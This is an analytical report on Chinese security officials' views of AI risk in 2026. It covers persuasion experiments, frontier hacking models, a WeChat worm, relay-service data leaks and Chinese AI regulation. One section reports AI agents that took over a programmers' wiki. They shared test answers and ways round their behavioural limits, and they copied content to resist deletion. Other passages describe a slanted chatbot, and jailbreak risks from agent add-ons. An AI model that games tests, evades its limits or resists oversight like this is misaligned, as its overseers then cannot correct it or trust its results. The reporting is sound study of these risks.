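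The six tweets came from the same model in the same minute, so writing quality can hardly explain the gap. An operator also needs an audience, which AI does not provide. Reaching people inside China is harder still, because the authorities block most foreign platforms and Chinese companies censor the domestic ones. These controls probably make Chen's scenario less likely in China than in the open societies where researchers have measured it, though Chen might see that as a reason to keep the controls.

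### Does AI change minds?

Suppose the content does reach people. Researchers have tested what happens next in several large experiments, mostly with conversations rather than posts.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation could get people to act, such as by signing a real petition with their name and email address. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to everyday use. The researchers built a working chatbot, gave American voters a month to get used to it, and then secretly instructed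 it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

| Experiment | People | What the AI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | Argued openly on one of 707 issues, for about nine minutes | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale on average; an estimated 15.9 with the most persuasive set-up |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14,779 in the UK | Urged people to sign a petition, for about seven minutes | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more signatures in two studies |
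| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | 1,406 in the US | Argued openly about basic income | 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points in a yes-or-no vote |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of stealth | 2,566 in the US | Slipped in arguments when the subject allowed | 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point in a yes-or-no vote |

The larger numbers give Chen's argument some support. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. An open-weight model that fits on a laptop became as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o once the researchers had trained another model to pick its most convincing replies, so a poorly funded group could have a persuasive model too. A 200-word written message moved people by about seven points, which is less than a conversation did, but such messages are closer to the posts that Chen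 describes.

His emphasis on rumours fits the results less well. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, it did so more often but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use evidence. When the researchers pushed for maximum persuasion, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, against an average of 16 per cent, but the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. If that holds in China, a chatbot that gives people many accurate facts about corruption or unemployment could harm the Party at least as much as one that spreads lies. Targeting, another common fear, added less than half a point on average.

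The petition study may be the most worrying for a ruling party. It found no correlation between how far a conversation changed people's attitudes and how far it changed their behaviour. Attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, so AI was getting sympathisers to act. A government that fears protest has reason to care, because the people it would least like to see organised are those who are already unhappy but have never acted. However, signing an animal welfare petition in Britain takes a minute and carries no risk, whereas a political petition in China can lead to a police visit. Seven minutes with a chatbot may do little to persuade people to take that risk.

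These large effects all depend on people having the conversation. Velez and colleagues chose a subject that could come up naturally in many conversations and tested their instructions on real ones beforehand, but after five weeks only a third of targeted users had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. The resulting one-point change in a hypothetical vote was too small to distinguish from no change.

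In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved Americans by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. He considered the effect small but clearly larger than that of a campaign advertisement. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Campaigns may not get the same results, according to Nature Asia (2025), because the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

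None of these experiments took place in China. People there who have heard only one side of a subject might react more strongly to the other side, or they might distrust it because officials have warned them about foreign manipulation for years. The experiments suggest that AI can persuade people who agree to listen, but the hostile forces Chen describes would still need to find such people.

### When the model itself gives the wrong answer

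In that sentence, Chen blames people who misuse AI. Other Chinese officials and scholars also worry about the output a model will give an ordinary user, even when no one is misusing it.

Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, raised this at a press conference on 1 September 2026, twelve days before Chen's article came out. 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported that she listed five areas of AI risk. Under the last, "technological hegemony", she accused certain countries of using their advantage in training text for "value infiltration" and of inventing unfavourable test reports on other countries' models. Unlike Chen, she did not put political security first or give it its own heading.

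A language model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it in English and from outside China. Its answers about Taiwan or the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 will tend to reflect those sources unless its developer trains it otherwise. A Chinese company that uses the best available text may therefore import political views the Party doesn't want, even if no one intends it. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse or deflect such questions, and their developers have to show regulators before launch that the models do so.

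In *人工智能时代意识形态风险的生成逻辑与科学防范* (2024), Liu Weibing of Fudan University's School of Marxism argues that AI systems generate something like an ideology of their own through their training data, their algorithms and the commercial purposes that companies give them. He sees risks at three stages. Capitalist incentives and opaque algorithms first influence which ideas a system produces, recommendation algorithms then enclose people in bubbles, and finally foreign values may take hold in online subcultures. Part of his remedy is to use AI for socialist purposes. Liu writes as a scholar, not for the ministry, but his abstract used the term "value infiltration" two years before Wang used it in public.

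The claim that models carry their developers' values has some merit. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi and to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident widely known as "Teacher Li". Most readers outside China will approve of both refusals, but a Chinese police officer might reasonably observe that an American company had decided what the tool would do for the Chinese state. Companies can also introduce a slant, on purpose or by accident. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

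It is unclear how much such a slant would change Chinese opinion. The eight-week experiment is close to a direct test, since its chatbot slipped a political view into everyday conversations, and it barely changed anyone's opinion. In an earlier part of the same project, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60 per cent of that shift remained three weeks later. A slanted model therefore seems to influence people most when they ask it about the subject.

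Chinese officials could fairly object that an eight-week experiment on one policy is a poor guide to a technology that people may consult on everything for decades. Nobody has yet run such an experiment for years. But the models in the British experiments were most persuasive when they gave people information, which is what someone who asks a chatbot what happened in 1989 wants. A government that has kept that information from its citizens has more to lose from a truthful answer than one that has not.

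Open-weight models make this worry harder to manage. If operators can turn off the safeguards that stop a Chinese model from running fake accounts, they can probably also undo the training that stops it from discussing forbidden subjects. Releasing open weights, China's preferred way of spreading its AI abroad, thus limits the Party's control over what that AI says.

### Dissent and foreign attack

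The main objection to Chen's argument is that it treats a foreign government's covert campaign and a Chinese citizen's criticism as the same kind of threat. His wording allows this because "hostile forces" may be foreign, but people "with ulterior motives" can live anywhere, and the phrase doesn't help officials distinguish a paid agent from an angry resident. Under the official definition of political security, an argument that someone other than the Party should rule counts as a threat even if it is honest and comes entirely from within China.

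OpenAI found that the user's reports on "cyber special operations" covered Japanese prime minister Takaichi and Chinese dissidents as targets of one programme, and that a single X account attacked both Takaichi and Teacher Li. OpenAI attributes the work to law enforcement and the public security services, which are separate from Chen's ministry, so it is evidence about the Chinese security apparatus more than about the MSS. In the June report, users whose vocabulary suggested police work asked ChatGPT to assess the "public opinion risk" of protests, petitions, traffic enforcement and bullying in schools. They also asked it to design a system to monitor the social media accounts of "key persons".

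These operations seem to work better against individuals than against public opinion. According to the user, operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. The user also described goading another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account by late November 2025. The user said operators had also posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in America. Some targets reportedly posted less or gave up. Linvill likewise told Tang that Spamouflage has been better at suppressing information, by harassing Chinese people abroad, than at persuading Americans.

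Chen's sentence mentions easily produced rumours, fake accounts and the deliberate stirring of division, all of which the user's reports describe as tools of the Chinese state. Chinese officials reject such accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesperson at the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Tang that China "has never and will never interfere" in American elections.

Officials answer the wider objection by appealing to sovereignty and social stability. On sovereignty, they argue that each country may decide how to protect its own political system, and that powerful countries use talk of openness to impose their values. Wang's complaint about value infiltration and Chen's promise in China Daily to oppose "hegemonism" are both part of this argument. On stability, they argue that false and inflammatory content hurts ordinary people. Wang warned that AI can endanger social order by confusing facts,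 misleading users and polluting what people read online. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, a June 2026 essay in the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, quotes Xi on the need to protect "the people's interests" along with national security.

Both arguments have some force against covert foreign campaigns. American officials also treat these as a security threat, and few governments would accept hundreds of foreign-run accounts posing as their voters. Neither argument does much to justify treating sincere, true criticism from Chinese people as a threat. One of the status reports that OpenAI read described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a single pro-Taiwan tweet. If she did post it, she was expressing an opinion, and that was enough for the police to act without a foreign power or a false rumour being involved.

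## Why does the ministry see foreign AI models as a danger?

In his September article, Chen worries that outsiders may use foreign AI models to break into Chinese computer systems, and that Chinese people may give away secrets by using the models at work. His ministry had already issued public warnings about leaks in June.

### Why Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber?

In the Chinese text that 金融界 carried, Chen says Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in hacking. He calls part of this stage "vulnerability industrialisation", which means finding software flaws in bulk that intruders can use. He also expects fully automated attack and defence, with AI fighting AI. He writes that some countries and organisations can already find flaws quickly and combine them into a complete attack with little human work. Attacks therefore become cheaper and need less skill.

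Chen's claim is about what the models can do, and much of the evidence for it came from the companies that made them. Martin points out that Chen does not accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

According to 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics industry newspaper, Mythos first became known when a configuration error exposed a draft blog post. In the draft, Anthropic called the model its most powerful yet and described its cyber risks as unprecedented. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a preview only to selected organisations. The company said that Mythos could find and confirm unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. It had found thousands of serious flaws, many of them unnoticed for ten or even twenty years, according to 马's *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案* in the newspaper Global Times.

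Test results supported the company's description. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours to complete. Mythos was the first model to complete every step, and did so in three of ten attempts, according to *Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), from the Chinese security firm NSFOCUS. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Staff at a real company might notice an intruder and respond, so success in the simulation is weaker evidence that the model could break into a real network. But a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts may still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

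OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber about a month after Mythos, as a limited preview for vetted security teams. According to GMT8 Press' *AI giants compete fiercely!*, OpenAI did not present the preview as a large enhancement. Chinese commentators wrote mostly about Mythos, and Chen may have added OpenAI's model to show that more than one American company was developing such models. His warning was easier to believe because both companies had kept these models from the general public, which suggested that the developers also thought them too risky to release freely.

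### Who got access, and why does it matter to China?

Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme to help them strengthen their defences, according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) lists the American and British governments among the users, along with Amazon, Apple and Google. The network equipment company Cisco has described using both Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber to stress-test its defences. No Chinese organisation appears in these accounts.

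An organisation that has such a model can find and repair flaws in its own software before an attacker discovers them. One without the model has to rely on slower methods or wait for someone else's repair. This gap matters less for software used worldwide, because when Apple or Google fixes a flaw in a phone or a browser, Chinese users can install the same update. It matters more for software written in China, such as WeChat or the programs that run a Chinese power company, because the members of Project Glasswing have little reason to check it.

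Chinese security officials must also consider that the US government might use its access to look for flaws in Chinese systems and keep them secret. Chen offers no evidence that it has done so, but a counter-intelligence service would be careless to rule it out.

Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that foreign researchers have long linked to the MSS. Li argues that Anthropic created "an exclusive AI club" to preserve America's lead through a monopoly. Li concludes that China needs technology it controls, because its national security would face grave threats if other countries cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards.

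Li also reports that Anthropic said it feared misuse. That fear would explain most of the exclusion by itself, because a company that gives a dangerous tool only to defenders it trusts will leave out nearly everyone, including most of America's friends. Yang and Zhang, in *Anthropic's Mythos model will make every country more vulnerable to economic disruption*, describe alarm among business leaders and policymakers around the world, and even the Trump administration, which had been feuding with Anthropic, seemed keen to work with it on protection. Still, a restriction that is sensible for safety can also leave China weaker, and Chinese officials have to plan for that effect whatever Anthropic's motive was.

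Li's complaint also shows that the ministry's fear of Mythos is partly a wish to have a similar model. Neither Li nor Chen argues against building such models. Chen's remedies include more research on chips and software, which would help China build its own.

### The Chinese reaction from April to June

China's cybersecurity industry quickly saw a business opportunity. On 17 April, ten days after Anthropic's announcement, 中国电子报 wrote that people in the industry were already calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon-grade" model. The newspaper expected Mythos to hurt older security businesses and unsettle share prices at first but enlarge the market later, and predicted that Chinese companies with their own security models would benefit most. In 马's article for Global Times, industry experts called the model's abilities a "double-edged sword" because both defenders and attackers could use them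 to find flaws.

Scientists were more worried and described the danger as one that countries share. From 17 to 19 April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers at the Royal Society in London. They signed a statement asking countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that, on current trends, groups with little technical skill could acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Chen makes much the same point about falling skill requirements and costs, but in an article about foreign threats.

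The best-known Chinese response came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360. On 24 June, at a major cybersecurity conference in Beijing, he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said it had already created a new kind of strategic deterrence. OODA Loop reports that he said it had sped up the discovery of flaws a hundredfold, which he described as a "terrifying change", and that he called the Americans "astute" for setting up Project Glasswing. He expected many of China's critical facilities and important industries to face frequent cyberattacks over the next few years.

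Zhou also used the speech to pitch a system made by his own company, 360, as Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) noted. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported in *周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026) that 360 had one product for finding flaws and another for automated defence. Zhou said that the first already matched Mythos. It had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about three per cent. The rest may be genuine flaws that nobody had checked yet, but a mostly unconfirmed total is weak evidence that the product matches Mythos.

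The nuclear comparison is misleading about how hard the technology is to match. Very few states have built nuclear weapons, and it took them years. If 360 really did match Mythos, it did so within eleven weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Other Chinese developers were also catching up. At the end of June, Mallett (2026) reported in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* that a newly released Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting flaws and that the US government was concerned. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) described Chinese security firms and leading state universities as developing AI agents and training specialists for offence as well as defence.

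People in Chinese industry had been using stronger language about Mythos than Chen did for five months before he wrote about it. He repeated a common view without the sales pitch, and his position as a minister gave that view authority.

### The WeChat worm

The most concrete example of the danger came five days before Chen's article, when Calif, a small security company in Palo Alto, California, announced that it had used AI to build a worm for WeChat. A worm is a program that spreads itself from one device to another. This one could take over an account through an incoming call, even if the owner did not answer, and then use the account to reach the owner's friends. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) estimates that an attacker could have compromised more than a billion phones or accounts. The ministry publishes its warnings on WeChat, and Chen's article appeared there too.

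Calif says its team and the AI found the flaw and wrote the first working attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week. Such a project used to take a larger team months. Calif reported the flaw to WeChat's owner, Tencent, in July. The researchers say Tencent at first banned their WeChat account, but the company later confirmed the problem and released fixed versions of the app, according to *Researchers Build WeChat Zero-Click Worm Hijacking Phones via Calls* (Poireault, 2026).

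The figure of one billion is an estimate of what might have happened. Calif, a security start-up, demonstrated the worm on three of its own phones, and such companies gain customers from dramatic results. But Tencent confirmed that the flaw was real and fixed it, and the speed of Calif's work supports Chen's claim that AI is making attacks cheaper.

The case gives less support to Chen's focus on two restricted American models, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Calif used several models, some from leading American laboratories and some open-weight, and declined to name them. Limiting access to the two restricted models does not stop attackers from using open-weight ones. Calif's staff also did important work themselves, choosing the target and deciding how to test the worm safely. If Anthropic and OpenAI had never built Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar worm might well have appeared somewhat later.

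Chen's six paragraphs on AI risks do not mention the worm, although he may have finished writing before Calif announced it. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) presented the worm and Chen's article together as signs that Beijing was beginning to see AI's dangers differently. Xie Zongbo, a 42-year-old AFP interviewed in Shanghai, was not alarmed. He thought the news might be "a good thing" because someone had found the hole and closed it.

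### Are AI-driven attacks actually increasing?

Western intelligence partners share Chen's view of the technology. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning that they expected frontier models to transform attack and defence within months, according to Newsweek's *Why the AI Nightmare Is a Dream Come True* (2026). Newsweek also reported that Mythos had, in certain contexts, been able to penetrate some of the US National Security Agency's most secure networks. These governments are unlikely to exaggerate the danger to help Beijing, so their agreement is good evidence that Chen's technical concern is more than propaganda.

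Martin wrote in September that reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but nobody had yet seen a matching rise in cyberattacks. Defenders may have found and fixed many of the new flaws first. Attackers may also need time to turn a flaw into a working attack, and victims do not always notice an intrusion right away.

The record number of reports fits Chen's claim that AI is industrialising the search for flaws, but it does not alone show how much of the increase comes from AI. Attacks did not rise to match, which suggests that the wave of automated attacks on critical infrastructure he fears had not begun when he wrote.

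Chen seems right that attackers need less skill than they used to. Two operators in the Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for flaws were undergraduates, who would once have struggled to find unknown flaws in a major security product. However, the group used an ordinary commercial product rather than a secret American weapon, and its members appear to have been in China.

Chen writes that "some countries" can carry out complex attacks with AI. China may be training to do the same, if the leaked documents about a Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries are genuine. Each side's preparations would then give the other a reason to prepare further. Jia Zijian, founder of the Singapore company Inspired AI, told AFP that the Americans would feel exposed if China's abilities were strong enough, and that China would be just as vulnerable if the Americans were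 strong and it lacked defences.

### How a relay service exposes data

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially serves users in mainland China. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that many Chinese developers want the companies' models anyway, mainly because the models are better at coding. A grey market of relay services has grown to supply them.

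The ministry explained how AI relays work in a WeChat notice on 8 June 2026, which Xinhua's website reprinted as 国家安全部's *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026). The user sends a question, document or code to the relay, which passes it to the company that runs the model and returns the answer. One account gives access to many Chinese and foreign models, and the user can pay by ordinary Chinese methods, often at less than the official price. Some relays also let users get round network restrictions, the developer's authorisation rules and limits on sending data abroad.

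This arrangement can expose the data in several places.

| Where the data is | What the ministry says can go wrong | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's device | Criminals use a hidden "back door" in the relay to install harmful code | Thieves of passwords and cloud accounts, or people who monitor the device |
| The relay's server | The operator keeps what users send without proper encryption, or secretly sells it | Other AI developers, who use it for training |
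| A server abroad | The relay sends data out of China without the security assessment that the law requires | A foreign company, and anyone with access to its records |

The ministry also warns that some operators cheat customers by charging for an advanced model but supplying a weaker one, or by reducing the computing power behind it. Users may then make decisions based on bad answers.

Most of these dangers come from the relay's operator. A dishonest one could steal passwords, sell customers' data or substitute a cheaper model even if the relay offered only Chinese AI. Only the transfer of data abroad depends on a foreign server. The notice is therefore much closer to consumer protection than Chen's article is. But the ministry adds that the leaked material could include state secrets, and it gives a hotline for reporting anyone who uses a relay to steal them.

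The ministry's tone is surprisingly mild. It acknowledges that relays are cheap and convenient and fill a gap in the market, and it does not tell people to stop using foreign models. It recommends using official or properly authorised platforms, removing sensitive details before sending anything, and changing passwords and keys regularly. Because neither Claude nor GPT is authorised by its developer for ordinary use in mainland China, anyone who followed the first recommendation literally would have to give up those models.

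People in China turn to unreliable middlemen because they want American models but American restrictions block direct access. If Anthropic and OpenAI served China directly, fewer people would need these middlemen, but more Chinese data would go straight to American companies, which the ministry would probably like even less.

### Spies who collect and users who leak

Chen's September article warns of espionage on a larger scale. He writes that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect material from websites, search it for patterns and build profiles of people. He says they want important national data, trade secrets and citizens' private information.

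He names no agency and gives no case, but the method is easy to understand. In June, the Beijing news site 京报网 published a secrecy reminder, *警惕“无感”泄密！这几个场景要注意* (2026), which explains that pieces of public information that are harmless separately may be revealing when combined. It cites a foreign journal's view that government purchasing notices are the most direct way to monitor a country's mineral stockpiles. An analyst could combine such notices with official statements, military activity and market prices to work out how much of a stockpile is for military use, and AI makes this work faster and cheaper.

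Any capable intelligence service, including China's, would probably use AI this way. The danger also has little to do with whether Chinese people use foreign chatbots, because a foreign agency can collect purchasing notices from public websites even if every office in China uses a Chinese model.

Chen says that some Chinese users lack security awareness and process sensitive information with foreign AI products, causing data to leave China on a large scale. He does not estimate how much data.

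The ministry had already publicised a case on 14 June in which a careless research institute employee broke the rules by using AI software and leaked secrets, according to 央视网's *某科研机构人员违规使用AI软件导致泄密 国安部最新披露* (2026). It aimed the warning at new graduates, who start work at that time of year. The Beijing secrecy reminder, published three days earlier, described what may be the same case. A researcher uploaded core data and experimental results to an AI application to save time on a report, and classified information leaked.

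The Beijing account does not identify the application as foreign. Under the reminder, officials must never enter state secrets, work secrets or sensitive internal material into any internet-connected AI application. This rule is more consistent than Chen's emphasis on foreign products, because a Chinese company can also store data badly or lose it to hackers. Chen could reply that Chinese regulators can at least order a domestic company to delete the data, but have little power over one in California.

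Some of the best public evidence for Chen's complaint comes from cases that Beijing is unlikely to want to cite. The user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" gave an American company details of staff numbers, methods and targets. Anthropic worked out where two of its Chinese-speaking users were studying. Both companies were investigating misuse, which most readers outside China will consider a good reason to look, but the cases show that an American AI company can learn a great deal about Chinese users from what they type. Chen offers no evidence on whether American intelligence agencies obtain such information.

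### Agents that nobody told to do this

AI agents add another way for data to leak, because they can act on a device or a website without asking at each step. Chen's example is the open-source program OpenClaw, or "Lobster". China's national internet emergency centre and MIIT had published advice on its risks in March 2026. In June, the centre warned that some add-ons for agents could lead users to break a model's safety limits or let someone else use their device to mine cryptocurrency, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家互联网应急中心提醒：部分智能体技能包（Skills）存在越狱和挖矿风险* (2026).

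On 17 September, four days after Chen's article, his ministry described how a group of agents linked to the American company OpenAI had taken over a German wiki for programmers in May and June while carrying out test tasks. 央视新闻's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026) reported that the agents posted more than 10,000 messages there, sharing answers to the tests and ways round the limits on their behaviour. When the site's administrators began deleting pages, some agents posted warnings while others made copies or pointed to new addresses.

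The ministry was mainly concerned that a trick learned by one agent could quickly become available to all of them. It also accused the companies involved of knowing about the behaviour within weeks and failing to disclose it promptly, and said that something similar had then happened on another foreign platform. The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, because the owner of a small website cannot prepare for a danger that only an AI company knows about. The ministry advised users to limit what agents may do, avoid giving them free access to the internet or to accounts, and stop them at the first sign of trouble.

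This notice is more concrete than anything Chen wrote about foreign models, although the affected site was German and the ministry reported no harm in China. It does not show that American agents are more likely than Chinese ones to behave this way. Kevin Xu, who runs a US technology hedge fund, told AFP that the two countries have similar AI safety problems, but they "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China". So the ministry may find it easier to illustrate its warnings with American failures, even if Chinese companies have had comparable ones.

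## What tighter oversight does the ministry want, and what already binds developers?

Chen Yixin's September article ends with a list of requests, from closer coordination among departments to new laws on AI. In China Daily's account, he does not assign any of this work to an agency.

Part of Chen's list comes from Xi, who in July 2026 called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to the Xinhuanet commentary. Chen's proposed laws and monitoring platform would cover the first three. China already has more extensive rules than Chen's complaint about outdated law suggests, which affects how much his proposals would add.

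### What Chen asks for

Several agencies share responsibility for AI policy, but the MSS signed neither the 2023 measures on generative AI nor the May 2026 opinions on agents. Closer coordination could mean that the CAC consults the ministry before issuing a rule, or simply that agencies tell each other about incidents sooner. Chen might also prefer a coordinator more concerned with security than the NDRC.

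The request for stronger security reviews builds on an existing system. Under the Cybersecurity Review Measures, in force since February 2022, the CAC leads thirteen bodies, including the MSS, in examining the technology that critical infrastructure operators buy and how large internet platforms handle data. The CAC could strengthen these reviews by applying them to AI models bought by banks and power companies, and the ministry would automatically take part. Reviewing every powerful model before its release would be a much bigger step. As China Daily summarises it, Chen's request could mean either.

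Chen wants the AI security supervision platform to monitor risks better and give early warning. He also wants more research on where AI is heading. The platform could build on the guidelines for AI emergencies that TC260 published in September 2025. They cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, and rank incidents in four levels of severity, according to AI Safety in China. Companies are to monitor their models' inputs and outputs, prepare response teams, and report significant incidents to regulators. A national platform could collect those reports so that officials notice when several companies have the same problem.

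The CAC or the national internet emergency centre, which already publishes warnings about AI agents, would be an obvious choice to run the platform. If the MSS ran it, companies might have to send an intelligence service records of what people type into chatbots. Chen worries about foreign agencies obtaining that kind of information, and Chinese users could reasonably worry about their own country's agencies obtaining it.

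Chen's request for research on chips and software would help developers rather than restrain them. It follows Xi's April 2025 call for self-reliance, as reported by Xinhua. Chen's security argument is that Washington cannot cut off chips that China designs and makes itself. But training a model on Chinese chips instead of American ones would not make it less likely to leak data or help a hacker.

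Chen's final request, for specific laws on AI research, development, application and oversight, could change the most. China's main AI rules take effect when a company offers a product to the public, so a law on research and development would apply to laboratories much earlier.

### What is already in force

| Rule or proposal | Date | Legal standing | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force 15 August 2023 | Binding departmental rule | Security assessment and registration before launch |
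| Labelling measures | In force 1 September 2025 | Binding departmental rule | Visible and hidden labels on AI-made content |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI | In force 1 November 2025 | Voluntary standard that regulators rely on | Tests of training data and answers |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force 1 January 2026 | Law, without new duties for developers | State support for AI, ethics and risk monitoring |
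| AI ethics review measures | Issued 2 April 2026 | Departmental rule, on a trial basis | Ethics committees that review projects |
| Opinions on agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | Policy guidance | A plan for rules that vary with risk |
| Rules on AI companions | In force 15 July 2026 | Binding departmental rule | Limits on emotional services, strictest for minors |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Proposed 16 October 2026 | Draft | Licences for listed technologies |
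| General AI law | None | Unofficial expert drafts only | Varies by draft |

The 2023 measures remain the centre of the system. A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, such services include ordinary chatbots. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China.

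Registration is now routine, and foreign companies also register. In November 2026 Shanghai announced six newly registered services, and Apple registered its AI service for use on tablets and laptops, according to headlines on the financial news site Yicai (第一财经).

In *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), Yicai reported that the cybersecurity bureau of China's police ministry had warned companies that registration is a procedure for entering the market and "not proof of safety". A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model must complete its own listing and assessment. The bureau also complained about firms that buy security equipment and leave it unused, or write policies that nobody follows. If a company cannot prove that it carried out a policy, inspectors may treat the document as evidence of bad management.

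### What the content test measures

To prepare for registration, companies rely on a national standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025), which replaced a TC260 technical document from 2024. The standard is voluntary in form, but a company that ignored it would have trouble convincing the CAC that its model was ready. It sets these minimum numbers:

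| What the company checks | Minimum sample or question bank | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 randomly chosen items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions, with at least 1,000 drawn for a test | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | At least 95% refused |
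| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 kinds of unacceptable content in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate answers in services such as medical advice.

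The requirement in the last row of the table stops developers from making a model politically safe by having it refuse every question about China. The standard requires a bank of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, and a model fails if it refuses more than 5% of them.

A model can pass the answer test even if 100 of its 1,000 answers are unacceptable, which is surprisingly lenient for a government so worried about political content. But the company can add filters, and the standard requires a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. The CAC can also act against a registered service if its answers later cause trouble.

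These tests measure the content of a model's answers. They could reveal that a chatbot insults a national hero or invents medical facts, but they are poorly suited to showing whether it can break into a power company's network. Testing that would require giving the model a computer, tools and a target.

### Labels, the Cybersecurity Law and the courts

The existing rule that best matches Chen's first danger, cheaply made political rumours, is labelling. Companies must put a visible label on AI-made text, images, sound and video where it could mislead people, and hidden information in the file. Platforms that carry the content also have duties. Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, accepts in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* that tools for removing labels are improving along with the labels. A foreign group that fakes a video of Chinese leaders will not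 label it, so the rule mainly controls honest users and ordinary companies.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025. The CAC's Party office and the legislature's legal affairs commission drafted the amendment together, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision.

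Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much Article 20 matters. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes it as "the statutory bedrock" for AI oversight. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, so it creates no new binding obligations for developers. Both descriptions are fair, since regulators can now cite a law passed by the legislature when they write new rules on risk monitoring, even though the article itself doesn't bind companies.

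Under the amendment, a network operator that neglects its security duties, with especially serious results, can be fined up to ten million yuan (about $1.4 million), and the individuals directly responsible up to one million yuan. Zou presents both limits as part of the same effort to balance development and security. The fines punish poor network security, so they would apply to an AI company that left its own systems open to hackers, but not automatically to one whose model helped hackers break in elsewhere.

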